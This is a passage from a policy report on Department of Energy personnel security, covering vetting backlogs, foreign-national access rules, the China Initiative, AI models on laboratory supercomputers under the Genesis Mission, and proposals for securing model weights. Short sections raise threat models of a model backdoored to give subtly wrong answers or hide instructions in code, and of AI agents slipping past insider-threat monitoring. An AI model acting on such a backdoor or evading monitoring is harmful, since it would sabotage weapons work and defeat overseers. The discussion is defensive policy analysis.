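Continuous vetting was meant to save investigators work. They no longer repeat whole investigations of people with nothing new to report, but the system also generates alerts that somebody has to review. Czyz reported that alerts across the government rose from about 30,000 a quarter in fiscal year 2023 to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Part of the increase is due to more people being enrolled.

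Some alerts need a full inquiry by DCSA, which joins the same queue as new applicants' cases. According to the council's supplemental report, the number of such inquiries rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring of 2026. DCSA's total backlog had fallen to 98,000 cases in January but was over 152,000 by the end of June. The main progress report gives a backlog of 121,000, and the council does not explain the difference. More military hiring and other new requests also added to the queue.

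A growing backlog usually means longer waits later, so the shorter times of early 2026 may not last. The council called the increase "concerning". If DCSA moves investigators to the alerts, applicants will wait longer. If it doesn't, people who already have access will keep it while doubts about them go unexamined, which is the more dangerous delay.

### What vetting can and can't detect

Vetting is good at finding problems that leave a record. Debts, arrests, bankruptcies and undeclared trips show up in databases, and continuous vetting finds them sooner than a reinvestigation every five years would. Investigators are also fairly good at catching people who lie about facts that can be checked, such as whether they were fired from a job.

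Problems such as heavy debts and false statements on forms are worth finding, even though few of the people involved are spies. A person with heavy debts is easier to bribe, and one who lies on a form may also lie about a missing disk. But as with mass polygraph screening, nearly all continuous vetting alerts will concern loyal people, so an alert justifies asking questions but is not evidence of disloyalty.

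A change of loyalty may leave no record, which is why vetting was little use against Theodore Hall. Automated checks would probably have missed Wen Ho Lee's copying too, since he had no arrests or money troubles to trigger them.

In routine reinvestigations, investigators talked to an employee's neighbors and coworkers every few years and had some chance of hearing that he had become bitter or secretive. A database search is very unlikely to reveal this. The loss from ending routine reinvestigations is probably small, because people tend to speak well of their neighbors, and prosecutors have not credited a routine reinvestigation with starting any of the laboratory cases since 2000. But DOE now depends more on colleagues who speak up and on monitoring of its networks.

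The benefit of turning away unsuitable applicants through vetting is hard to measure because the government does not know what the people it rejected would have done.

### After the clearance ends

Employees lose their clearance when they leave, but they must still keep classified information secret. The nondisclosure agreement that every clearance holder signs is binding for life, and so are the laws on Restricted Data. Pedro Mascheroni was prosecuted under those laws two decades after leaving Los Alamos.

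A departing employee attends a final briefing and signs a form acknowledging these duties. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *DOE Clearance Topics of Interest*, the employee's manager usually conducts the briefing and also signs the form, which must reach the clearance office within three working days.

After a person's clearance ends, DOE has little contact with them. A retired weapon designer no longer has to report trips to Beijing or new foreign friends, and DOE has no clearance left to suspend. A few people do keep their access. DOE can let former Senate-confirmed presidential appointees keep their clearances and can waive the need-to-know rule for them.

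The government could extend some reporting duties to former designers for the first few years after they leave, when their knowledge is freshest. But this would require private citizens to report their holiday travel, and those most likely to sell secrets would be the least likely to comply.

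## Foreign nationals at open-science laboratories and supercomputers

Foreign researchers rarely need a clearance at the open-science laboratories, but DOE still checks who they are under separate rules, which Congress and the department tightened in 2025 and 2026.

### Why the laboratories admit them

DOE's "user facilities" are computers and instruments that outside scientists compete to use. Few universities could afford to build them, and researchers who intend to publish their results generally use them for free. Admitting foreign scientists gives the laboratories more proposals and skills to draw on, and foreign governments help pay for some of the biggest projects, such as the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment.

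American policy has favored this openness since 1985, when President Ronald Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify whatever needs to be secret. The main objection is that some unclassified work in fields such as quantum computing may help a foreign military long before anyone considers classifying it.

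### The latest counts

The most recent figures come from DOE through members of Congress, and they count different things. In a letter of 23 June 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee quoted the department's numbers for Chinese nationals in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. The three-year totals below come from Senator Joni Ernst's office, as quoted in the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026).

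| Period | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021–August 2024 | Visits by Chinese nationals | 28,028 |
| | Visits by Russian nationals | 1,608 |
| | Visits by Iranian nationals | 304 |
| Fiscal year 2023 | All foreign nationals given access | About 40,000 |
| | Of these, citizens of China and Russia | Over 8,000 |
| Fiscal year 2024 | Chinese nationals approved to work at the laboratories, without permanent residents | About 3,200 |
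| Fiscal year 2025 | Short visits by Chinese nationals | About 1,900 |
| | Long research assignments | About 1,300 |
| | Employees | About 2,100 |
| | Uses of user facilities, on site or remote | Over 5,000 |

The 1,900 visits in 2025 probably do not represent a collapse from the 28,028 of the previous three years. The earlier total averages about 9,300 a year, and the four categories for 2025 add up to about 10,300, though that sum is not a count of people because one person can appear in several categories. The 2024 figure comes from The Tribune's *US senators urge ban on Chinese citizens at national labs*, which describes these people as having received "clearance". They had received only permission to work on unclassified projects.

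None of these figures is broken down by laboratory. Cotton and Lee apparently did not have that information either, since they asked DOE what assessments it had made of how Chinese nationals were concentrated in particular laboratories. The breakdown matters because a thousand Chinese physicists at a neutrino experiment would pose a very different risk from a thousand in advanced computing.

### From a proposal to a login

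Oak Ridge and Argonne give computing time on their main supercomputers, Frontier and Aurora, to projects rather than to individuals. A Chinese citizen who works at a German university would therefore need a project to run a climate model on either machine.

The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) reviews every project description for export controls. The project's leader must sign OLCF's *Principal Investigator's Agreement* (2024) before anyone on the team gets an account, and must report any change in the work so that the laboratory can review it again.

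Export controls cover information as well as goods. If an engineer in Tennessee shows controlled design software to a Chinese colleague in the same room, American law treats that as an export to China. The rules mostly exempt research that scientists ordinarily publish, so a climate model should be easy to approve. A simulation of a rocket nozzle might need a license, and Oak Ridge would set conditions for the project.

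The researcher's university also has to accept a user agreement. In 2008, the researcher's institution and the laboratory's contractor both signed it, according to NCCS, the Oak Ridge center that houses the facility. The current agreement for nonproprietary research covers publication, export control and intellectual property, among other subjects.

She then applies for an account. *What you need to do*, the guide to Argonne's computing facility (ALCF), asks foreign applicants for a passport number, immigration papers, a curriculum vitae and a separate request form for foreign access. The project's leader must also approve her.

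OLCF denies accounts to people from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, the countries it cites from a Commerce Department rule on exporting computers. China and Russia are not on that list. NCCS's *Account Flow Chart* (2008) also includes a check against lists of restricted people and organizations.

DOE's own review comes next. The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), also known as Order 142.3C, replaced the 2021 version on 31 March 2026. The facility enters her request in a central database, the Foreign Access Central Tracking System. Because she is a national of what DOE calls a Country of Risk, she also fills in a questionnaire about:

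- ten years of jobs, with no gaps;
- her publications and coauthors;
- any money from the Chinese government in the past seven years, including recruitment programs;
- any service in the Chinese military, intelligence or security services;
- close relatives who work for the Chinese government.

DOE's counterintelligence office then asks other agencies whether they hold information about her. This "indices check" is valid for two years. She can't start until it is complete, and DOE recommends allowing 45 days. A user from a less worrying country on DOE's sensitive list may start while the check is running, unless the laboratory is one of NNSA's.

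A US citizen must make the final decision on each access request. At many sites this is a laboratory official to whom DOE's local manager has delegated the authority. Counterintelligence officers advise but cannot veto a request. If the local DOE manager disagrees with their assessment, the question goes to a senior official in Washington. If that official also disagrees with the counterintelligence director, an under secretary decides. This process gives the scientific side a fair hearing, but it also leaves most approvals to people who want the research done.

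Once approved, she proves her identity, which OLCF's *Documents and Forms* allows users to do by video. Staff then activate the token that generates her login codes, and she can log in from Germany. The terms for Aurora in ALCF (2026) forbid her to share an account or token and require her to keep her own computer free of malware. OLCF requires every user to reapply each year and disables accounts unused for a year.

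### On site and online

DOE's order covers remote access as well as visits, so a researcher working from Germany goes through most of the same approval process as one who travels to Tennessee, though the practical controls differ.

A visitor needs a host, who must understand the work and answer for the visitor's conduct. The request must name the areas the visitor will enter, and the site's security plan determines when the visitor needs an escort. Nationals of a Country of Risk may not host anyone from a country on the sensitive list, even if they are long-standing employees. Approval at one laboratory does not carry over to another, according to Berkeley Lab (2026), and each new visit needs a new request. Berkeley Lab asks for 60 days' notice for people from sensitive countries and does not offer a faster process.

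A remote user can't overhear a conversation, photograph a whiteboard or plug in a device at the laboratory, but staff there can't see who is at her keyboard or who is watching her screen. The login codes make it harder for a stranger to use her account, but they don't stop a colleague who has borrowed her token. Cotton and Lee wrote that DOE itself had found thousands of remote users working "with limited oversight".

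OLCF's *Sensitive Data Rules* warn researchers who handle sensitive data that foreign nationals may be on the system while their code is running. The facility protects the data by restricting access to the parts of the machine each job uses, rather than by keeping foreign nationals off the system. That is reasonable for sensitive unclassified work, but it would be a poor way to protect weapon data, which DOE keeps on separate classified networks.

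### From a moratorium to a risk matrix

The present rules grew out of the Wen Ho Lee affair. In 1999 some members of Congress proposed a moratorium on visitors from sensitive countries. The defense authorization act passed that autumn instead required a background review of each such visitor to the weapons laboratories and halted their visits until DOE had certified its security measures. DOE could grant waivers, and the open-science laboratories kept their existing rules. DOE issued the first version of Order 142.3 in 2004.

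By 2018 officials were more worried about staff with two employers than about visitors. Foreign governments, especially China's, were offering scientists money and laboratories through recruitment programs such as Thousand Talents. Some of these programs let scientists keep their American jobs, and some told participants not to disclose the arrangement. In June 2019 DOE Order 486.1 barred department and contractor employees from joining programs run by countries the department considered a risk. DOE widened the order in 2020 to cover other activities sponsored by those governments.

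A ban of this kind is practical because officials can check whether someone signed a contract with a Chinese university far more easily than whether that person passed on an idea. It also gives them grounds to act if someone lies about the contract, as in Turab Lookman's case at Los Alamos.

At about the same time, DOE drew up its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging technologies it wants to protect that are neither classified nor export-controlled. An earlier version of Order 142.3 allowed but did not require DOE to restrict access to these subjects by nationals of a Country of Risk. An amendment recorded in DOE's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program Change Chart* made an enhanced review compulsory for restricted subjects, and the 2026 order keeps that requirement. The local DOE manager must agree to proceed, a written statement must explain how the access benefits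 the United States, and an under secretary or a delegate must approve.

The climate modeler avoids this review because the order exempts people who do research under a user agreement at most of DOE's open user facilities. An Oak Ridge employee of the same nationality would go through it if the subject were restricted. The exemption keeps the facilities usable, since under secretaries can't read thousands of requests. But it depends on the type of agreement rather than the subject, so two Chinese citizens who run the same calculation on the same computer can face quite different scrutiny.

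### What is in force for the four countries

Congress went further in 2024 with the defense act for fiscal year 2025, which bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the three weapons laboratories, the nuclear weapons production plants and the sites that directly support naval nuclear propulsion. The ban began on 15 April 2025 and exempts areas open to the public. A Senate committee had proposed barring citizens of those four countries and Cuba from every DOE laboratory, AIP reported.

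DOE's order calls this an absolute prohibition that no internal process can override, but the energy secretary, or the NNSA administrator for NNSA's sites, can waive it for an individual. According to PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §6222*, a summary of the statute, Congress must receive 30 days' notice and assurances that the visit serves national security, that the visitor will see no classified or Restricted Data, and that a review found no undisclosed military or intelligence ties.

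The statute exempts US citizens, permanent residents and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the following year's defense bill restricted inspectors from the four countries, but the codified law exempts them. The 2026 order does not mention permanent residents, but it presents the ban as the statutory one, so their exemption presumably still applies.

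The table shows how the rules work for several people.

| Person | Weapons laboratories | Staff job at an open-science laboratory | User of an open-science computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese or Russian citizen | Barred without a waiver | Checks before starting, and enhanced review for restricted subjects | Checks before access, no enhanced review |
| Iranian or North Korean citizen without a green card | Barred without a waiver | The energy secretary, deputy or an under secretary must approve a first request | The same, and Oak Ridge refuses accounts |
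| Chinese citizen with a green card | Exempt from the ban, but subject to the usual checks | Same as other Chinese citizens | Same as other Chinese citizens |
| Canadian citizen born in China | Outside the ban unless an agent of one of the four countries | Same as a Chinese citizen | Same as a Chinese citizen |
| US citizen born in China | Outside these rules | Outside these rules | Outside these rules |

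Congress based its ban on citizenship, while DOE's order also considers a foreign national's birthplace and employer. A Canadian who was born in Shanghai and left at the age of two must therefore fill in the long questionnaire for the rest of her career, or until she becomes a US citizen.

Nationals of countries on the sensitive list cannot directly supervise a cleared contractor employee without a waiver. People who already had access when DOE issued the order do not face the new risk matrix requirements until they renew that access, so the requirements will take a few years to have their full effect.

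A broader ban is still only a proposal. The House's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2025* (GATE Act) would keep nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba out of all 17 laboratories. It would also revoke existing approvals, although DOE could grant waivers. In June 2026, the Senate version's sponsors complained in EIN Presswire's *Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs* that Democrats were blocking it in committee.

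### The evidence of harm

The best-known evidence comes from Strider Technologies, a company that analyzes public records to trace state-sponsored technology theft. In September 2022 it reported that at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos returned to China between 1987 and 2021 to do research. Fifteen had been permanent staff, and at least one of those had held a Q clearance. Most of the others had been visitors or postdoctoral researchers. Strider linked some of the scientists to Chinese work on hypersonic missiles, warheads that penetrate deep underground, and quieter submarines.

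Career records are good evidence that China deliberately recruits from American weapons laboratories and that some recruits went on to military research. They can't show what anyone learned at Los Alamos that he couldn't have learned at a university. Strider did not establish that any of the 162 had passed on classified information. It also counted only those who went to China, so its figure doesn't show what share of the laboratory's Chinese scientists stayed in America and worked for American programs. Its findings are weaker evidence about Oak Ridge or Argonne, because they concern a weapons laboratory, which the 2025 ban now closes to most such scientists.

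Congressional investigators have looked at publications instead. A House committee reported in December 2025 that researchers with US funding had written more than 4,000 papers with Chinese institutions, some in sensitive fields such as quantum technology and AI. Publication records show who works with whom, and can reveal that a partner belongs to a military university. But anyone, including the Chinese military, can read a published paper, whether or not it has a Chinese coauthor. Any harm would come from what the collaborators taught each other before they published, which a list of papers doesn't show.

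DOE's inspector general raised concerns in an older review, reported by Lobsenz in Defense Daily, that one NNSA laboratory let researchers from non-sensitive countries bring in their own laptops. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Could Improve the Department of Energy’s Pilot Vetting Process* (2026) examined a trial of vetting in the department's international office and made two recommendations, aimed at formal policies and consistent practice. Audits like these, and GAO's 1997 study of unchecked visitors, can identify gaps in security procedures but seldom determine whether anyone used those gaps to steal. Criminal cases come closer to proving individual wrongdoing, but there are few of them, and Jianyu Huang's case did not settle what, if anything, his research gave China.

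Supporters of a ban cite the risk of future coercion as well as past theft. Cotton and Lee point to China's National Intelligence Law, which they read as obliging every Chinese citizen, wherever they live, to help the intelligence services on demand. Eleven senators argued in January 2026 that this law, together with Beijing's record of threatening people abroad, makes adequate vetting impossible. The weakness they identify is real, because an indices check finds only what agencies already know about a person, and someone with a clean record could later be pressured through threats to his parents.

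But what such a person could hand over depends on where he works. Much of what he could hand over from a user facility will be in a journal within a year or two, while a year's head start may be very valuable in the subjects on the risk matrix. The case for exclusion is therefore much stronger for restricted subjects than for neutrinos or climate, and a ban at all 17 laboratories would treat them alike. MeriTalk reported a narrower criticism from Paul Dabbar, a former under secretary for science, who said DOE's rules left officials and laboratory staff too much discretion.

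### The China Initiative

The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft, and prosecutors soon also charged university scientists with hiding Chinese jobs or grants. In December 2021 MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases with more than 150 defendants. Nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted.

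That conviction rate can be misleading because most defendants without a conviction had never had a trial. Many were in China and out of reach, and other cases were still open. The initiative also had successes against spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal aircraft engine secrets, and a judge later sentenced him to 20 years.

The cases against academics went badly, and two of them concerned DOE grants:

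- **Gang Chen**, a mechanical engineer at MIT, faced charges of concealing Chinese ties when he applied for DOE money. Prosecutors dropped them in January 2022, reportedly after DOE officials said the department had not required him to disclose them.
- **Franklin Tao**, a chemist at the University of Kansas, was convicted in 2022 over an undisclosed position in China. The trial judge threw out the fraud convictions. In 2024 an appeals court overturned the last one, for a false statement, because it had not affected any funding decision by DOE or the National Science Foundation.
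- **Anming Hu**, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, won an acquittal in 2021 after a first jury could not agree.
- **Charles Lieber**, a Harvard chemist who is not of Chinese descent, was convicted of lying about his part in Thousand Talents and of tax offenses. He served two days in prison and six months of house arrest.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its National Security Division, said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping the cases by country had created a harmful impression of bias. In the Tao and Chen cases, prosecutors also made the mistake of treating a failure to disclose as fraud on the government before establishing that the government had asked for the information or considered it important. DOE now asks directly about foreign government money in its questionnaire,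 which is fairer to applicants and makes a lie easier to prove.

### Lost talent

The Princeton sociologist Yu Xie and his colleagues surveyed about 1,300 researchers of Chinese descent at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, and thinking about leaving is much easier than leaving. The survey is good evidence that many of these researchers were afraid, but weaker evidence of how many left the United States.

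The delays are better documented. Berkeley Lab advises managers to allow an extra 60 days to hire anyone from a sensitive country, even for a remote job. An on-site interview counts as a visit and needs its own approval, which can also take 60 days. A good candidate with another offer may not wait, but nobody has published a count of how many candidates have withdrawn because of the delay.

Both sides of this argument can cite the 162 scientists Strider identified. Strider counted them as a loss of American know-how to China, but they were also trained researchers who had worked for American employers. A rule that sends more such researchers home protects whatever they have not yet learned, but it also gives the recruitment programs more candidates. Whether the country gains depends on how sensitive the work was and how many would have stayed, and DOE has not published data on either.

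Officials also lack good data on whether security reviews treat people fairly. GAO's *Research Security* (2026) examined the five agencies that spend the most on outside research, which must not discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin when they look for improper foreign influence. GAO could statistically analyze cases using data from only one of the five. It made seven recommendations about assessing the agencies' safeguards.

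## AI models on laboratory computers and the Genesis Mission, 2024–2026

Clearances and foreign-access reviews determine who may use a laboratory's computers. Since 2025, some of these computers have run AI models made by private companies, and one of those computers is on a classified network used for weapons research. DOE does not hire or supervise the people who built the models.

### OpenAI's model on Venado

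Los Alamos installed the Venado supercomputer in 2024 and first used it for research on subjects such as new materials, disease treatment and the power grid. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install on Venado one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), scientists at all three weapons laboratories would share the system. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a classified network.

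OpenAI had to hand over a copy of the weights of o3, then its latest reasoning model. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up a model. Anyone who has them and a large enough computer can run the model without the company's help. In May 2025 an OpenAI representative brought the weights to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases, with armed guards, according to a Vox passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

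On 28 August 2025 NNSA (2025) announced that Venado was running OpenAI's models on the classified network, and listed plutonium ageing among the subjects scientists would study. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reported that the model now had access to some of the country's most sensitive nuclear weapons data.

Staff adopted the model quickly, and one manager told Vox he was surprised "how fast people became dependent on it". Bob Webster, the laboratory's deputy director for weapons, dismissed comparisons with Skynet, the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of its AI office, said he had never discussed with colleagues whether AI might cause a global catastrophe. Webster and Fairchild were answering a reporter's questions about doomsday, so their comments are weak evidence of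 how carefully the laboratory has considered ordinary insider problems, such as an employee using the model to find files outside her project.

### Who holds the weights and what OpenAI can see

Los Alamos has a copy of OpenAI's model weights on Venado, a government computer, so the laboratory's system administrators look after the company's most valuable trade secret as well as the government's secrets. The copy does not update automatically, so each new model requires another delivery.

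The laboratory runs the model itself on a network that DOE keeps separate from the open internet, so prompts do not pass through OpenAI's servers as they do with ChatGPT. But OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on AI safety from its researchers who hold clearances. To review a use, someone at the company has to know roughly what the laboratory wants to do.

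OpenAI did not say in its announcement how many of its researchers hold clearances, or whether they can read scientists' prompts and the model's responses. DOE's clearance and need-to-know rules still apply to these researchers, including the ban on clearances for unspecified work, so the company cannot have an entire support team cleared in case Los Alamos needs help.

DOE has since made agreements with many more companies. In December 2025 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that left the terms of particular projects to later agreements (OpenAI, *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy*, 2025). By January 2026 it had brought in two dozen technology companies (FedScoop, *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals*). *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) lists Anthropic, Oracle and Nvidia among the partners.

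Many of these companies are offering access to their models rather than copies of the weights. If a company runs the model on its own servers, it receives the prompts, and what its staff can read depends on the contract. That may be acceptable for open research on batteries, but not for weapons work.

### The Genesis Mission order

President Donald Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The comparison is odd from a security point of view, because General Groves kept the wartime sites apart and the new project is meant to connect them.

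The order tells the energy secretary to build an American Science and Security Platform that brings together:

- DOE's supercomputers and secure cloud computing;
- AI models trained for particular sciences;
- AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out a series of steps with little supervision;
- government, company and open scientific data;
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing.

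The order's security provisions are strict but general. The platform must meet "applicable classification, supply chain security, and Federal cybersecurity standards". DOE must set "uniform and stringent" rules for outside collaborators' access to data and models, and procedures to ensure "the highest standards of vetting and authorization of users and collaborators". The order does not define those standards, and LawAI, a legal research group, noted that it refers to no particular regulations.

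The secretary had a deadline for most of the technical work:

| Deadline | What the order required |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | List at least 20 national science and technology challenges |
| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computing resources available, including those of companies |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more data securely |
| 22 July 2026 | Review laboratories' capacity for AI-directed experiments |
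| 21 August 2026 | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability for at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president, and again every year |

The vetting procedures have no deadline. The order requires the annual report to cover the platform's status, users, scientific results and partnerships with companies, but not vetting or security incidents. A department short of time and money will usually start with the work it has to report on.

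Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, said in early 2026 that security was part of the work from the first day. Teams used AI to attack and defend their own systems and were also considering counterintelligence, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*. Such exercises are a good test of defenses against hackers, but a much weaker test of defenses against a user with a valid account who collects data for someone else.

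### What DOE had delivered by November 2026

DOE demonstrated the platform at a conference in Washington on 22 July 2026, a month before the deadline. It played a prerecorded video, which disappointed some of the audience, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. The video showed a "Model Access Gateway", where a user picks a commercial model, generates a key and starts work. The platform also has a single login, so staff of laboratories, universities and private companies can all sign in with their employer's credentials.

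The order required DOE only to "seek to" demonstrate an operating capability, so the department can reasonably claim to have met that requirement. But a recorded video is poor evidence that the platform was already working for ordinary users, or that its access controls worked.

DOE brought Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge, into service in less than a year. By October, the department had chosen 297 research projects at 369 institutions (Department of Energy, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026). The October awards alone came to $159 million (Graham, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, 2026). Companies and other partners had promised $2.5 billion in computing and AI tools.

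FedScoop reported that the teams chosen in July would get access to the platform. If each of the 369 institutions had only ten users, DOE would have to check about 3,700 people, many of whom have never worked at a laboratory. The order also calls for fellowships and internships that give students access.

DOE published a public fact sheet on its one-year results on 24 November 2026, the day the first annual report to the president was due. The fact sheet is separate from that report, which the order does not require DOE to publish.

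Funding for 2027 was still unsettled. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft included about $468 million for Genesis work, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). If DOE adds vetting duties without paying for them, the work will probably fall to site staff who already have other jobs, as it did with the insider threat working groups.

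### NNSA's plans for classified AI

A week after Trump signed the order, NNSA (2025) issued a request for information asking companies, universities and research groups how it should use AI on classified work. The request covered building and running AI on classified systems, preparing training data, improving models, and structuring partnerships, with responses due by 23 January 2026. Its stated aims included developing nuclear weapons faster and building "self-improving" models for physics and engineering. The request does not commit the government to anything, so it is better evidence of NNSA's goals than of its current capabilities.

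NNSA took its first large step on 30 June 2026, when it announced a cloud computing system for Secret Restricted Data, set up with Amazon Web Services (NNSA, 2026). It is the first cloud authorized to process such data for the whole weapons complex, and it will run NNSA's first Genesis projects. It connects the laboratories with the production plants so that designers and manufacturers can use the same tools.

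The plants will benefit greatly if they no longer have to wait for files from the laboratories. But the shared system carries a larger version of the risk Los Alamos took when it moved its disks onto a network. Separate systems at each site limited how much one dishonest employee could reach, while a shared system depends on access controls to set that limit. NNSA said the cloud maintains the boundaries its work requires, but it did not say in the announcement who administers the system or which Amazon employees hold clearances.

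### Company engineers without clearances

DOE's published clearance rules cover company staff who want to see classified information, but they are less suited to engineers who shape a model and never visit a laboratory. Someone at an AI company could train a model to give subtly wrong answers about certain calculations, or to hide instructions in the code it writes. That person would have harmed the weapons program without holding a DOE badge or account, so they would not be an insider under DOE's definition. The Genesis order's vetting rule would not cover them either, because it applies to people "seeking access" to the mission's resources.

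The order's supply chain requirement is a better fit because it treats the model as a product the government should inspect. But nobody can inspect a model's billions of numbers for a hidden flaw as reliably as a technician inspects a valve. The laboratories also check weapon calculations against old test data and other codes, which would catch some errors regardless of who introduced them.

### Models trained on mixed data

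When someone asks a model classified questions, the secrets are in the questions, the answers and any files the model can search, and the model's weights do not change. Training, however, adjusts the weights to fit the data, and a model can sometimes reproduce parts of that data later. If Los Alamos trained a model on secret reports together with published physics, nobody could separate the secret part of the weights from the rest.

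This is a practical possibility. Besides NNSA's request, the Department of Energy asked in *Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) for advice on preparing data from across the national laboratories to train AI.

Under the existing definition of Restricted Data, a workable way to handle a model trained on weapons secrets is to treat the whole model file as classified. The definition is less helpful when a model with no secret training data combines open facts into a real design detail. That output would be "born secret" before anyone had judged it. Nobody had reviewed the PARD files that Wen Ho Lee copied either, and scientists at three laboratories can now generate output much faster than reviewers can read it.

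In its April 2026 fact sheet *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, the Department of Energy promised an approach to the "security of data and models at different classification levels" but did not explain how officials would decide a model's level.

### One platform for open and classified users

The same team plans to serve "open, restricted, and classified environments", probably with several separate systems that use similar software. The open part, the American Science Cloud, already has a common login for the laboratories' research facilities, according to ESnet's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). NNSA's Secret cloud is a different system.

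DOE's published rules cover classified users and foreign nationals on open systems. An American at a private company who wants only unclassified access needs neither a clearance nor a foreign access review, so her vetting depends on procedures that the Genesis order requires but does not describe.

The single login makes this more important because, when a user signs in with an employer's credentials, DOE relies on the employer to know who she is and to close her account when she leaves. A large laboratory should manage that, but a ten-person start-up may forget to close the account. Anyone who copies a user's gateway key may also be able to use the model in her name.

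On a classified system, the harder problem is controlling which files the model can open. Suppose Venado's model could search every weapons report on its network, and a cleared engineer asked it about a warhead she doesn't work on. A colleague should refuse her under the need-to-know rule, but the model might summarize a report on it. To enforce the rule, the software would have to check the engineer's own permissions, including any Sigma authorization, each time the model opens a file for her.

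### Agents that hold accounts

DOE's infrastructure team wants the Genesis Mission platform to sustain "hundreds of agents performing lengthy scientific tasks" on both classified and open systems. The department's insider threat order defines an insider as a person, and its monitoring rules cover what individuals do. The Genesis order mentions AI agents only as tools, and neither it nor the team's fact sheet has a rule on what accounts agents may hold.

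If an agent works through a scientist's account, the monitoring software records its actions as hers. An agent that opens 5,000 files overnight would look like theft. After a few such alerts turned out to be harmless, analysts would have good reason to ignore the next one, which might be a real theft. Separate accounts for agents would avoid the confusion, but DOE would then need a rule assigning a person responsibility for each one.

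Most personnel checks do not apply to an AI agent, which has no debts, foreign relatives or drinking problem. Two-person control would also be weaker if both participants were agents running on the same model, because whatever misled one would probably mislead the other.

Agents are easier to control than employees in some ways. A laboratory can record every step an agent takes without invading anyone's privacy, limit its access to a single folder, and shut it down on suspicion without a letter, hearing or appeal. DOE could require these controls with a short addition to its insider threat order, and doing so would be much easier before hundreds of agents have accounts.

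## Applying laboratory personnel rules to AI researchers and model weights

Los Alamos keeps its copy of OpenAI's model weights on a classified network that only cleared people can use. OpenAI has its own copy, and no law requires employees with access to it to hold a clearance. Since 2024, several groups have proposed rules for AI companies that resemble those of the Department of Energy (DOE).

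### Security levels for model weights

Most of the proposals build on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, a research organization. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. They found 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A 2025 talk, *Security*, described level 1 as stopping only amateurs, level 3 as meant to stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 5 as meant for companies that a foreign state has made a priority target.

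*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo, 2025) called for a national effort to reach that level, the highest. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI companies and government specialists, then drafted a standard for it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims for companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to, so it starts with the parts that take longest, such as buildings, hardware and staff vetting.

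Under the draft, a company would keep its most capable models in "Weight Enclaves", groups of computers on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would be in a single building, built to much the same standard as the rooms where the government handles intelligence secrets. The company would also assign every employee to one of five sensitivity levels.

| Staff level | What the company requires |
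|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A "Private SF-86", modeled on the government's clearance questionnaire, a nondisclosure agreement and consent to monitoring |
| 3 | Also reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and references, and notice of travel |
| 5, custodians of the weights | Also special handling rules, and restrictions after leaving the company |

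The company would rescreen people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only level 5 staff could enter the secure areas without an escort, and they would always have to be with a second authorized person.

A more drastic idea is to move the work into a government program. In 2025, ClearanceJobs sketched a hypothetical version in which cleared data scientists would build AI on networks like those used for classified work and protect the weights like weapon designs. ClearanceJobs' business depends on cleared workers, so it would benefit if there were more of them. The task force's draft leaves AI development with private companies, but its authors doubt that companies can vet people well enough without government help.

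### What companies have adopted

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to model weights and had begun limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Practice elsewhere was looser, and the speaker in *Security* reported that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

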